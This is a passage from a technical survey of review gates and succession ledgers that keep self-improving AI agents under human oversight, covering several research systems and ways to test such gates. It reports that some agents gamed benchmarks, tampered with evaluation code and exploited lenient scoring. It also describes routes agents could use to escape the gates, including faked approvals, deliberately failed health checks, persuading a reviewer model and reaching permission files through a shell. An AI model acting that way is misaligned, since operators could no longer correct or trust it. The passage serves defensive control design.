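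Zhu and Wang start from the problem of several approved versions. Their work is a preprint from the company Accentrust, where both authors work.

Suppose a version of the system is allowed to submit payments, spend up to 100 units and run as a single copy. It produces two successors with harmless changes. A reviewer checks each against the old version's limits and approves both, and each receives the old version's rights. Although each approval was correct on its own, the successors can together spend 200 units, which nobody approved, and run as two copies.

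Zhu and Wang describe six failures in which every step looks acceptable when examined alone:

| Failure | What a local check finds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated budgets | Each successor stays within the old version's limit | Together they can spend the limit twice |
| Combined permissions | Each successor has only part of a forbidden combination | By cooperating, they carry out an action that nobody authorized |
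| Surviving descendants | A descendant that was offline presents a permission that was valid when issued | The permission comes from an ancestor that the operator has since revoked |
| Old and new versions active together | The new version starts, but a crash delays the shutdown of the old one | Both can act |
| Rollback that revives old rights | The restored files match their original approval | Spent budgets or withdrawn rights come back |
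| Self-certification | Several certifiers with different names approve the candidate | The same party controls the candidate and all the certifiers |

A digest check doesn't prevent any of these, because the files are exactly what the reviewer approved. In the rollback case, the check wrongly passes because the files match an earlier approval.

### Moving rights from one version to the next

Zhu and Wang keep the agents' rights in a ledger, a permanent record outside the agents. They also distinguish a version's contents from a generation, which is one authorized lifetime of those contents. Each generation gets its own identifier. In simplified form:

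**id = H( original grant, sequence number, parent, all ancestors, m )**

The ledger issues a new sequence number each time, so two generations with identical files still have different identifiers. Replacing one version with another takes five steps:

1. **Quarantine.** The candidate runs in isolation. It can be built and tested there but has no right to perform protected actions, such as payments.
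2. **Independent evidence.** A certifier approves the candidate in a record that names its identifier and manifest digest. The certifier must be under different control from whoever proposed the change. In a human review gate, this record is the reviewer's signed decision.
3. **Reservation.** The ledger sets aside rights for the candidate from what the old version has left. While the reservation lasts, the old version can't start new protected actions, because otherwise it could spend the budget that the ledger has promised to its successor.
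4. **One atomic commit.** In a single operation, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one. If the system crashes, it recovers either to the state before the commit or to the state after it.
5. **A check at every protected action.** A separate program, the broker, confirms that the version is active, that nobody has revoked any of its ancestors, that it may perform the complete action, and that enough budget remains.

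The reservation comes after the approval, so the old version can keep working while the reviewer decides. But the prototype has no timer that ends an abandoned reservation. An operator would need to add one, or a failed handover could leave the old version unable to act.

If one version splits into several, the ledger checks the whole family together, retires the parent and activates all the children in one commit. The children share what the parent had left. For every original grant, the ledger maintains this condition:

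**amount already spent + amounts left to all active versions ≤ original grant**

For example, a version with a grant of 100 units uses 25 and then splits in two. The children might receive 40 and 35. If the first child uses 10 and splits again, its children have 30 to share. Splitting never raises the total above 100, and the units a version has used still count after it is retired.

To guard against combined permissions, the broker requires a single active version to have permission for the complete action, including its source, destination and purpose. "Read customer data" and "send to an outside address" may each be acceptable, while "send customer data to an outside address" is forbidden. This check works only if the description of the action records where the data came from. If one version passes customer data to another as ordinary text and the broker has no record of its source, the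 second version could send it out.

An operator can revoke a generation and all its descendants at once. Each generation carries a list of markers for itself and all its ancestors. To revoke a generation, the operator adds its marker to a permanent set, and the broker then refuses any version whose list contains a marker in that set. If v1 led to v2 and v2 led to v3, revoking v2 also blocks v3, even if v3 was offline at the time, because the broker checks the set before v3's next protected action. Revoked processes may keep running, but they can no longer act through the broker.

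If a descendant is worth keeping, the operator can give the same files a new grant from an authority independent of the old one. The ledger allows this only once no version of the old family is active. The new generation has no parent, and the revoked markers stay on record, so renaming an old version doesn't free it from a revocation.

### Rollback to identical code

Suppose v1 used 90 of the 100 units in its budget before v2 replaced it, but v2 turns out to be faulty and the operator wants v1 back. The files are byte for byte the same as before. If the old approval also restored the old rights, v1 would have 100 units again, and anyone who could trigger rollbacks could refill the budget indefinitely. The rollback might also restore access that the operator had since withdrawn.

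Zhu and Wang therefore treat the restored v1 as a new generation whose parent is v2. It needs new evidence and a new authorization, and it can receive at most what v2 has left. *Lingering Authority* (2026) applies a similar rule to temporary permissions for coding agents. Once the system closes a permission, the agent can regain it only through a new grant.

SLSA's rules have a comparable effect for source code. A branch can move only to a descendant of its current revision, so a developer who wants the old files back has to add a new revision containing them. On a protected branch, this revision needs approval like any other.

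Requiring approval for rollbacks is difficult because they are often urgent. *Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes OurArk, a design for personal agents that keeps their code, prompts, tools and policies in one versioned repository. A person decides whether to merge each change into a protected branch, but if an update later fails its health checks, the agent automatically restores the previous revision. Waiting for a reviewer could leave a broken agent running or leave the user without an agent.

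An operator can keep most of this speed by preparing the fallback in advance. As soon as v2 goes live, the operator registers a copy of v1 as a candidate successor to v2, and a reviewer approves it. If v2 fails, only the reservation and the commit remain to be done, and the reservation stops v2 from starting new protected actions even before the commit. Zhu and Wang don't describe such a standby, but their rules seem to allow it.

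An ordinary rollback from v2 to v1 needs no revocation, because the commit already retires v2 permanently. In an emergency, an operator might instinctively revoke v2 first, but v2 could then no longer hand over to the restored v1. Revoking v2 after the rollback would also remove the restored v1's rights, because v2 is its parent. If the operator has already revoked v2, restoring v1 takes a new independent grant.

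A new review of identical files adds less when the gate controls only deployment, not budgets. The revocation formula lets v1 return under its original approval unless someone has withdrawn it, which seems sensible for emergencies. Automatic rollback should restore only the last approved version, with no more rights than the version it replaces. Otherwise an agent could fail its own health checks on purpose to return to a version with wider access. The operator also has to revoke approval for old versions with known security flaws, or a rollback may bring those flaws back.

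### Assumptions and tests

Zhu and Wang prove six results that correspond roughly to the six failures. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, which include the following:

- Every protected action passes through the broker.
- Identities and approvals are authentic, and a candidate cannot forge them.
- Nobody can rewrite the ledger or restore it to an earlier state.
- The ledger knows the parent of every version.
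- Descriptions of actions preserve every detail that matters to the rules.
- The ledger completes each change entirely or not at all.

Some of the other assumptions nearly state the conclusions. One requires the ledger to accept a transfer only if the new versions stay within the available rights, and another requires a revocation check at every action. The proofs show that these rules work together without gaps, but an operator still has to show that a particular program follows them.

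The tests used 32 cases, 14 that the system should allow and 18 that it should deny. Twenty-four covered changes to six parts of an agent, such as its code, model or memory policy, with two acceptable and two unacceptable changes for each part. The other eight covered succession, including the failures in the table. Zhu and Wang ran every case through two interfaces, direct calls and a message mailbox, and all 64 decisions were correct. Both interfaces used the same ledger, so their agreement shows that the commands reached it correctly but adds little evidence about the rules.

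They also compared the protocol with four simpler rules, which they wrote themselves as simplified models of existing approaches:

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Rights continue while the session lasts | 14 of 32 |
| Any change to the files ends all rights | 18 of 32 |
| Revoking a permission also revokes those derived from it | 23 of 32 |
| Each successor must stay within a fixed limit | 29 of 32 |
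| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 of 32 |

The rule that any change ends all rights misjudged every acceptable change because it never lets a successor inherit anything. The fixed limit did well because most cases involve a single successor. It missed the copied-budget case and two cases where a descendant relied on rights it should have lost. These scores depend on the mix of cases, so they don't indicate how often each rule would fail in practice.

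A separately written checker accepted all 64 original event records. Zhu and Wang then altered a security-relevant fact in 28 records and recalculated the surrounding digests so that a simple checksum would not detect the change. The checker rejected all 28 altered records.

Crash tests stopped the program at 16 points while it saved a handover. The program recovered to the complete old state 12 times and to the complete new state four times, and never left both versions or neither version active. Other tests had two candidates compete to succeed the same version. Five yes-or-no choices about the order of events gave 32 schedules, and in each one exactly one candidate won and the old version lost its rights. The commands ran one after another, so these tests don't cover simultaneous requests or a ledger spread over several servers.

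The researchers then used adapters to connect the ledger to two public systems. With OurArk, they created a descendant that inherited 176 files, restarted it in a new process and transferred the rights to it. The ledger accepted an action from the descendant and refused the same action from its parent. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents modify their own code, they used the system's editing tool to make one prewritten change. The handover worked again, but they didn't run the system's own improvement loop. Each adapter also replayed the 32 cases correctly, but these replays involved a single descendant, not 32 separate self-modifications.

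The prototype does not authenticate its callers. It looks up the declared proposer and certifier in a fixed list and confirms that different parties control them, but it doesn't verify signatures. An agent that could send commands to the ledger could claim to be the reviewer, and the ledger would record the approval as valid. Before using the protocol as a human review gate, an operator would have to require signatures from keys that only the reviewers can use, such as keys on hardware devices that must be touched to sign.

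The prototype also stores only a digest of the evidence, along with the word "approve". It can't distinguish a person's decision from a program's, so the operator has to reserve at least one certifier role for people.

### Changes to the gate itself

The gate's own code needs repairs too, and self-improving systems do edit the code that judges them. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to check the published changes of five systems for edits that falsified results or broke other integrity rules. In HyperAgents, which can revise its own improvement procedure, the model flagged at least one such edit in 73.6% of rounds. Of the edits it flagged there, 59% affected evaluation code. The best agents at the end of the runs still contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits.

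These figures are estimates. On edits the researchers planted, the same model found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The definition of tampering also doesn't depend on intent, so a flagged edit may be an honest mistake.

OurArk shows how easily parts of a gate end up inside the agent. Its repository includes the agent's policies, its tests and the code for its own updates, so the agent may propose changes to all of them. Zhao and Zhao consider the human-controlled merge the strongest boundary in the design. They acknowledge that the program that writes the changes has wider file access than it should, and that someone could alter the records of tasks and changes without leaving a trace.

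The people who maintain the gate should keep its code in a separate repository, with credentials that the agent doesn't have. The agent can report a fault in the gate without write access to it. At least two people should approve each change to the gate, including changes to its list of reviewers and the keys the gate accepts. SLSA lets administrators modify security policies, and an administrator who can do this alone can switch off review, deploy a version and switch review back on.

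Zhu and Wang's proof against self-certification also depends on this authority lying outside the system, because it assumes that a candidate cannot change the list of who controls each certifier. An agent that could approve a change to that list could register one of its own processes as an independent reviewer, and the ledger would accept that process's approvals.

When the maintainers replace the gate, they should stop all deployments until the new one is working. Under SLSA, if a control lapses, its record of continuous enforcement restarts from a new revision, and versions added during the lapse don't count as protected. Likewise, a team that discovers its gate was off for an hour should treat every version deployed in that hour as unapproved.

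A change to the gate can also affect agents that are already running. Gong and colleagues argue that developers must track changes to the evaluator and the updater as part of the system's configuration. Zhu and Wang's manifest includes a digest of the enforcement settings, so an agent approved under one set of rules needs a new authorization when the rules change. None of the manifest's eight fixed fields is specifically for prompts, so an operator who stores prompts outside the code and skills would have to add one. Otherwise, the agent could change its prompts without changing the digest the reviewer approved.

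## Reports from self-improving systems built with gates

Zhu and Wang tried their handover protocol mostly on prepared cases. Other researchers have let agents write changes to themselves and published what their gates accepted and rejected. None of the four systems described below requires a person to approve every lasting change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: scores in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code. Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia introduced it in 2025. It runs each new version on coding benchmarks and relies on the score instead of the proof that the theoretical Gödel machine requires.

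According to Sakana AI's project page, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A control version that could not improve itself did far worse.

The system keeps a growing archive of agents and can build a new one from any of them. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. An archived agent can therefore influence later versions even if nobody would choose to release it.

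Sakana AI lists four safety measures: sandboxes, human supervision, strict limits on web access, and a traceable record of every change. The abstract of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, mentions only sandboxing and human oversight as examples. Neither source describes a person approving a change before the system built on it, and the reviews Sakana AI mentions were of changes that had already occurred. As far as these descriptions go, people supervised the runs but there was no review gate.

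Some variants raised their score by defeating the measure instead of doing the task better, and the developers discovered this from the record of changes. The evaluator therefore has to run where the agent cannot alter it, and its evidence should not come from the agent's account of what it did.

### The Infinity Machine: a protected kernel

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a research agent that cannot modify its own evaluator. The software has two parts. The agent may change the *genome*, which contains its prompts, tools, stored skills, a playbook of lessons from earlier runs, and the procedure a meta agent uses to propose changes. It cannot write to the *kernel*, which contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, version history, spending limits and the gate. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the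 kernel.

A change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. The meta agent proposes one edit and states its evidence, the suspected cause of the problem and the failures it expects to fix.
2. The kernel rejects the edit if it affects more than 12 files or anything outside the genome.
3. The kernel tests the candidate on three development tasks and two held-out tasks.
4. It accepts the candidate if neither group's score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version.
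5. If the gain exceeds 0.3, the kernel holds the candidate for a person to review.

The last step makes sense because a sudden jump may mean that the candidate has found a weakness in the tests. But the threshold was too high for these tasks. The current version already scored 0.927 on the development tasks and 1.000 on the held-out ones. If scores are capped at 1, as they are for the system's research problems, no candidate could have gained more than 0.073, so this rule would never have triggered human review. It would also miss a change that weakens a safeguard without affecting the scores.

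Only one change that the system derived itself has gone through the gate. After 16 runs on research problems, the system added four pieces of advice to its playbook, such as not repeating searches recorded in earlier notes. The development score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the cost roughly doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. Ganesan notes that the gain is within the noise of a single test and that whether it would justify the cost is for a person to decide. All the system's research results came from its original genome.

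Small allowances could add up over a longer series of changes, because the kernel compares each candidate only with the current version. If five accepted changes each multiplied the cost by the permitted 1.5, the total cost would be about 7.6 times the original. Wei and colleagues derive a similar result for errors on earlier tasks. If each update may make them slightly worse, the limit on the total loss is the sum of the allowances. An operator can prevent this drift by also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version. A human reviewer who sees only the changes from the previous version needs the same comparison.

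**Three checks in place of a person.** Agents can also write new evaluators, which normally stay inactive until a person approves them. In the system's autonomous mode, three checks replace that approval:

- **Calibration.** The kernel runs the evaluator on cases with known answers. The evaluator must give the right values for valid solutions and must not reward invalid ones.
- **Adversarial audit.** A second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the evaluator accepts, and the kernel runs the evaluator on each of them.
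- **Blind re-check.** After the search, another agent, which never sees the evaluator, writes its own checker and applies it to the best solution.

The kernel starts using the evaluator after the first two checks but before the blind re-check, so the re-check can catch a wrong result but cannot keep a bad evaluator out of the search.

Ganesan ran this mode three times. In the first run, the audit found that the task was based on an outdated record of 215 code words, when a code with 223 was already public. Without the audit, the system could have reported a known result as a discovery.

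In the second run, all the checks missed a serious scoring mistake. The task was to find a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any input, but smaller networks received lower scores. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks tested whether the evaluator recognized valid solutions, but not whether it ranked better ones higher. The mistake did not affect the outcome because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons. Ganesan had made the same mistake on another task but cancelled that run before any agent started work.

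Ganesan considers flaws in the harness, not in the agent, the main remaining risk. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, and two of the verifiers that Ganesan wrote for hidden data were exploitable for a full round before they were fixed. In two of the four cases, the agents had mentioned the weakness in their reports. Reading those reports is an easy additional check, but it works only if the agent is candid.

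Ganesan made the most consequential changes to the system by hand, so they never went through the gate. For example, Ganesan replaced the list of search strategies for mathematical problems, and the next session produced one of the main results. A human operator is entitled to make such changes, but here the same person wrote them and decided to use them.

### L3M: new tools without new permissions

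*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that limits what a change can do, so that most changes don't need a reviewer. L3M is written in Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs.

In L3M, a permission is a token, such as one for writing to a particular directory or contacting certain websites. A program must present the token to perform the operation and cannot create one itself. A person grants the first permissions. An agent can start other agents, but it can give them only the permissions it is allowed to pass on, and it cannot increase its own.

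When an agent writes a new tool, the harness checks the tool's code the next time the agent starts. It first checks the code's form, because some Lean code can run during compilation. It then checks that the code uses only the kinds of operation it declares, and that the agent already holds the tokens for them. If the code passes, the agent gets the tool without anyone approving it. For example, a tool that counts unfinished items in the agent's own files needs only permission to read those files.

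Under the strict definition of a review gate, this is a bypass, because the person has approved only the permissions, not the new version.

Eisenach and colleagues prove that an admitted program directly names only approved building blocks, but not that the whole loading process can contain a malicious program. They argue for full confinement from the system's construction and from tests, and this argument relies on the Lean compiler and the code that performs the actual operations.

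Permissions also don't determine how well an agent uses them. An L3M agent can edit its own copy of its instructions, and the harness loads that copy when the agent next starts. An agent with permission to publish code could therefore delete an instruction to run the tests first, without new permissions.

A person must approve two other kinds of change each time. Only a person can publish an agent's improved instructions to the shared version that other agents copy. A person must also approve an agent's edits to the scripts that build software, unless the script is of a restricted kind for which the harness writes every command. L3M ties the approval of a build script to an artifact digest, so any later edit cancels the approval.

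**When L3M asks a person.** L3M also reviews individual actions, but by default only those that it cannot undo and whose reach isn't limited by a token. A second model judges whether the action is safe or risky, and may suggest another way to do the same work. The agent can then keep, change or withdraw its request. If the second model judges the action risky and the agent keeps its request, the two go through one more round of review by default. A person decides only if they still disagree.

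In unattended sessions, a setting replaces the person's decision with either automatic rejection or automatic approval. In a review gate, automatic approval would be a bypass, just like the timeout edge from review to deploy.

Eisenach and colleagues tested the system on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Only shell commands needed review, and they made up about a quarter of all tool calls. Of the reviewed commands, 2.4% ended in a stalemate, so a person would have had to decide about six of every 1,000 tool calls. No person took part in the test, because one of the two settings resolved each stalemate.

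| Setting | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|
| No review | 41.7% |
| Review, stalemates approved automatically | 40.5% |
| Review, stalemates rejected automatically | 43.2% |

The differences are too small to mean much with 37 tasks. Review did increase the number of model calls by roughly 85%.

The low rate of stalemates could partly reflect mistaken approvals. The reviewer's first verdict was unfavourable about a third of the time, but about nine in ten of the second rounds ended with a verdict of safe, after the agent defended its request. The researchers do not report how many of these reversals were justified. If the agent talked the reviewer out of a correct objection, no person would have found out. The figures also cover only single commands, so they do not show how often people would need to decide on lasting changes to an agent.

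Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from self-improvement. In a configuration without a shell, agents solved 27.0% of tasks when they could load tools they had written, compared with 24.3% when they could not, a difference of one task.

They also point out a weakness in using proofs to protect a system that can edit its own source code. The compiler rejects a change that breaks a proved property, but the agent can rewrite the property so that the change compiles. Someone other than the agent therefore has to control the specification as well as the tests.

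### The Self-Healing Harness: when a repair causes other failures

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested many more changes than Ganesan did. Their agents respond to failures by writing rules in ordinary language for their own behaviour. A program outside the agent selects which rules to keep, without human approval. The model's weights stay the same.

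The program replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two protected sessions, in which at least part of its work went well. It then keeps the rule if the target measure improves by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

In 16 runs with four models on three benchmarks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The program kept 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. Of these 383 rules, 211 (55%) improved behaviour on the failure they were meant to fix but made protected behaviour worse. These make up 26% of the 803 rules that replay accepted or rejected. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

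The true share of such rules may be higher or lower. Each round replayed at most two protected sessions, so the program could not detect harm elsewhere. But some of the 211 may have been false alarms, because an agent's performance varies between attempts and Tayebati and colleagues did not check whether repeated replays gave the same verdict. Scoring five sessions on four measures produces 20 scores that could fall. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 through random variation, the program would wrongly reject 46% of harmless rules.

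When replay isn't possible, the program watches the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the original failure stops or becomes sufficiently rare. This fallback includes no protected sessions. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was never available, the program rejected no rules in four runs. A gate with a weaker fallback gives only that weaker protection whenever its main check is unavailable. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the program would leave a rule pending until it had adequate evidence.

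A candidate rule can also affect the agent's behaviour while the program is still testing it. If the rule fails the test, it no longer affects the agent, but the agent may already have acted on it. A human review gate would have to confine such trials to an isolated copy until the reviewer decides.

Tayebati and colleagues tracked performance over time in five of the 16 runs, and in one of them, good rules worked badly together. That run used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. As the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, the agent's advantage over an unmodified agent fell steadily, from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to -0.016 in the last. The decline was statistically significant. Another run also declined, but not significantly, and the other three trended upward.

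Each rule had passed the gate. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the growing collection may have distracted the model, but the data do not distinguish between these explanations. A second check replays stored failure cases under all the active rules together. It flags a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could miss a smaller decline spread over many tasks.

A person who approved the rules one at a time could easily have made the same mistake, so reviewers also need to examine the whole set from time to time. An operator can also limit how many rules are active at once.

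The agents with the harness scored higher on average than the unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. The researchers did not test a version that accepted every rule immediately, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the gate.

### What these reports can establish about bypass

| System | What the agent may change | What decides | Where the decision takes effect | What people do | Main measurement |
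|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Benchmark scores | The search program, with all runs in sandboxes | Supervise runs and review past changes | SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50% |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, playbook and the procedure for proposing changes | Tests and cost limits | A kernel the agent cannot write to | Review unusually large gains; approve new evaluators outside autonomous mode | One change judged and rejected |
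| L3M | Its own instructions and tools | For tools, checks of form and permissions | The harness, when the agent starts | Set permissions, publish shared instructions, approve build scripts and settle stalemates | 2.4% of reviewed shell commands ended in a stalemate |
| Self-Healing Harness | Rules for its own behaviour | Replayed or later sessions | A program outside the agent | Have no part in accepting rules | 1,244 of 2,306 rules accepted |

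The developers of each system wrote these reports, and none describes an outside team trying to bypass the gate. The reports can document how the gates handled the changes that reached them, but not whether other changes could have bypassed the gates.

Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or escape a sandbox, but did not search the agents' records for them systematically. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent is not adversarial. They place the gate and its records outside the agent's tools, but do not defend against an agent that makes a change persist through another channel.

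L3M comes closest to ruling out bypasses, because its developers prove properties of the code that runs. They state that these proofs cover individual checks, not the safety of the whole system. They also warn that an agent with L3M's broadest permission can use a shell outside the sandbox and, through it, reach the files that define its own permissions. Only the review of that one command would prevent this. The operator should withhold this permission from any agent that must remain subject to a gate.

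### Every change or only the exceptions

Eisenach and colleagues argue for review by exception. They say human attention is the one resource that does not grow with computing power, so a system can grow only if people are not involved in every step. In their view, the alternatives are an agent that constantly asks for approval and one that people trust blindly.

Agents in the Self-Healing Harness proposed an average of 144 rules per run. At five minutes per rule, a reviewer would need 12 hours for an average run. Experiments on reviewers are needed to show how well people would judge the last of these rules.

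Reading a rule may also be a poor way to find its faults, because a rule can sound sensible and still make the agent worse at an unrelated task. The 211 rejected rules suggest that this happens often. Automated tests are better suited to finding such effects, so there is good reason to run them before a person reviews a change, but the person's decision is still necessary.

The main argument for reviewing every change is that reviewing only exceptions requires someone or something to recognize them. The eight-step agent has an edge that lets "minor" changes skip review, so whatever classifies a change as minor becomes part of the trusted computing base. The Infinity Machine flags unusually large gains, but a harmful change may not produce one. L3M flags disagreement between two models, but the models can share a blind spot, or one can persuade the other.

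Reviewing every change also makes the gate much easier to verify. If some changes are exempt from review, a static search can only confirm that every deployed version was either approved or classified as harmless, and someone still has to show that the classification is right. Two of the failures in these reports, the reversed score and the slow decline under 70 rules, produced no signal that would have triggered human review.

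The disagreement is about whether something other than judgement can limit the harm a change might do. A new tool that can only read files the agent could already read is a reasonable candidate for an exception, if the confinement works. A change to the agent's instructions is a poor candidate, because it can alter how the agent uses every permission it has. Changes to permissions, evaluators or the gate itself should always go to a person.

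An operator can also reduce the number of reviews without making exceptions, by letting the agent try any number of changes in an isolated environment and having a person review only the version due to go into service. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, this would mean one review when the best agent leaves the sandbox, instead of one for every agent in the archive. The reviewer would have to judge all the accumulated changes at once, which is harder than judging a single edit. But the tests would also cover the changes in combination, so they would be more likely to catch a decline like the one under the 70 rules.

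## Testing the gate and auditing its records

The reports on these four systems do not establish whether a change could have bypassed the gate. An operator can test this safely by planting faults in an isolated copy of the gate. On the live system, the operator can compare the running versions with the approvals on file.

### Checks that cannot fail

If a gate has never blocked an unapproved version, its records look the same whether it never received one or is unable to block one.

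In *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), an example from ordinary software, ten models changed real code repositories, and automated tests checked whether the changes broke anything. The researchers also planted faults to find out how good the tests were. The measured breakage rate was 13% where the tests caught the planted faults and 0% where they were too weak to catch them. The rate was lower there because weak tests miss damage, not because the models were safer.

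*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes the same problem in a program that verifies evidence about AI agents before publication. An outside engineer showed that the program accepted false results. One of its checks had found no mismatch because it had nothing to compare. Hill then switched off the program's 112 refusals one at a time, rerunning all the tests each time, and every test still passed for 75 of them.

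This method is called mutation testing. Each deliberately damaged copy of a program is a mutant, and the tests catch it if at least one test fails.

### Mutation tests for a review gate

For a review gate, each mutant lacks one of the conditions for deployment. The table shows five mutants, with a one-day limit on approvals.

| Fault planted in a copy of the gate | Test that should expose it | Correct response |
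|---|---|---|
| The gate ignores whether an approval exists | Request deployment of a harmless version that nobody has approved | Refuse: no approval |
| The gate accepts expired approvals | Request deployment with an approval that is 25 hours old | Refuse: approval expired |
| The proposer can edit the acceptance rule | Use the proposer's account to lower the number of required reviewers from two to one | Refuse the edit |
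| The gate compares names instead of digests | Approve a version, change one character and request deployment under the same name | Refuse: different contents |
| The gate treats silence from the approval store as a yes | Switch off the store and request deployment | Keep the old version |

Each invalid test request should have only one defect. If the 25-hour-old approval also lacks a signature, the gate will refuse it for the missing signature, and the test will pass even on a mutant that ignores expiry. The test should therefore also check the reason for the refusal. The suite needs a fully valid request as well, because a gate that refuses everything would pass all five tests in the table.

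The test of the proposer's account has to run with the same accounts and permissions as the real installation, because a misconfigured folder can let the proposer overwrite the rule even if the gate's code has no flaws.

Repairing known faults may do little to improve the rest of a gate. After Hill repaired four faults, the tests caught 39 of 119 mutants, compared with 37 of 112 before. The repairs had added seven refusals, most of them untested. Hill then wrote a test for every refusal whose mutant had survived, which raised the figure to 112 of 119. A set of 16 falsified samples, made to prove that the program could refuse, caught only 10 of the original 112 mutants on their own.

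The tests must also pass on the undamaged gate before anyone counts mutants. Hill's first measurement after the repairs gave a false perfect score because two tests were already failing, which made the script count every mutant as caught.

Testers can't find a missing refusal by switching off the existing ones, and one of Hill's four faults was a missing refusal. They should therefore derive mutants from the rule the gate has to enforce as well as from its code. Hill measured only one program, which Hill had also written, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

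*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports a similar experience with software that limits how often agents may repeat their work. The proof that the software terminates relied on three conditions in the code, only one of which had a test. One untested condition was that the count of repair rounds be kept in a permanent log, so that a restart could not reset it. When the researchers moved the count into memory, the program ran forever and no test failed. A mutation test therefore needs a time limit, and exceeding it should count as a failure.

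### Exhaustive checks of a small model

If a gate's decision depends on only a few facts, a program can check every combination. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* does this for the automated gate that admits changes to a self-improving system. The checker went through all 72 possible inputs of a model of the gate and confirmed five invariants. Besides the fixed acceptance criteria and the ban on relying on outdated tests alone, they are:

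- The gate adopts a change only if it brings a verified gain and passes adversarial tests.
- The operator can reverse every adopted change in one step.
- The decision depends on verified correctness, not on the model's reported confidence.

The preprint pairs each invariant with a model deliberately broken to violate it. The checker caught all five models and produced a counterexample for each. These tests stay in the suite, so the suite will fail if a later edit stops the checker from detecting violations.

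In the experiment that raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, the gate also rejected a planted candidate that had become more confident but not more accurate. This single run on specific models shows that the gate can work in practice, but it does not strengthen the proof.

The exhaustive check leaves several things unproved about the running code. The model takes facts such as "the tests are fresh" as inputs, so if the code that determines freshness is wrong, the gate will apply its rules correctly to a false input. The check also doesn't prove that every change goes through the gate. Because it models a single decision, it doesn't cover crashes, lost messages or simultaneous requests.

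The preprint uses a second method to connect the code to a related model of how the system authorizes actions. The test suite replays recorded runs through the model and fails if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million artificial legal runs and rejected a handmade run with a bypass. This shows that the model can distinguish legal runs from illegal ones, but not that the real program never produces an illegal run.

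### Causing failures at the worst moments

Fault injection means deliberately causing a crash, a delay or a lost message at a chosen point to see what the system does. For a review gate, the risky points lie between the reviewer's decision and the moment the new version starts.

| Injected fault | What a faulty gate might do | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| A crash after approval but before activation | Activate whatever files are waiting when it restarts | Check the digest and approval again before activating anything |
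| Activation succeeds, but the confirmation is lost | Record a failure and leave the new version running | Ask the infrastructure which version is running |
| The same request arrives twice | Start a second copy, or replace a newer version | Recognize the request and do nothing |
| The reviewer never answers | Deploy after a time limit | Keep the old version |
| The approval log cannot be written to | Deploy without a record | Refuse before activation |

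The preprint *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests such faults on software that carries out agents' actions. It compares a full set of safeguards with simpler configurations in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. A separate record at the target showed what had really happened. When Xu injected invalid permissions, the configuration without a prior check carried out all 100 unauthorized actions, while the configurations that checked first carried out none.

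Crashes and repeated requests were harder to handle. Among 200 such trials, the simpler configurations repeated an action in 117 and the full one in none. When Xu switched off the step that checks the target for the action's outcome, there were still no repeats, but after each of 100 crashes the software couldn't determine whether its action had taken effect. A gate with this problem might report that the old version was running when the new one had already started. The trials used 24 constructed cases and a simulated target, so the figures are not failure rates for real systems.

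Whether a retry is safe depends on how the agent makes it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested three scripted strategies for handling a lost reply. Blind retries repeated any action that had already succeeded. Checking whether the action had succeeded before retrying worked unless the original action took effect after the check. Retrying with the same identifying key worked whenever the receiving system recognized the key. A deployment request should therefore keep its key through every retry.

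Another protection is to make the request conditional, such as "replace v1 with v2 if v1 is running". A copy that arrives later fails because v2 is already running. In Xu's tests with lost or delayed replies, conditional changes took effect only once, even in the simplest configurations. But if the operator rolls back to v1 and a delayed copy then arrives, the condition is true again and v2 comes back. A sequence number that increases with every deployment prevents this.

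Xu's results also show why the order of the records matters. The full configuration saved its evidence after each action and did not mark the action as complete without it. When Xu made the save fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A deployment gate should record its intention to activate a version before doing so, and confirm the result afterwards. If a confirmation is missing, the operator then knows which activation to check.

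### What it costs to wait

An operator can test how the gate handles a reviewer who doesn't respond by moving the test system's clock forward a week and confirming that nothing has deployed. The test should then send a late approval for a version whose predecessor is no longer running, which the gate should refuse. *Bounded Loops* excludes waiting for people from its proof that every run ends, because no limit on the machine's work can make a person answer.

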